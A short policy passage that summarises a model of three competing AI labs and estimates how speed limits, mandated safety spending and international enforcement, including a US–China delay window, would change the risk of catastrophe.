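In Gan's model, binding rules on speed would reduce risk more than anything a lab can do alone. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace they would choose together, its rivals would cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three to that pace would lower the risk to 6%. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, would leave the risk at 54%, partly because the labs would respond by speeding up.

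A speed limit on AI development would need enforcement, since each lab could gain by breaking it. Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

A rule that bound only American labs would also have to take China into account. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes the leading country is four to eight months ahead and estimates that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so the leader could delay for about a year before losing its lead. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than 12 months leaves a 47% risk, much lower than 75% but still far above 6%. A longer delay would require China to adopt a similar rule or American officials to accept a Chinese lead.
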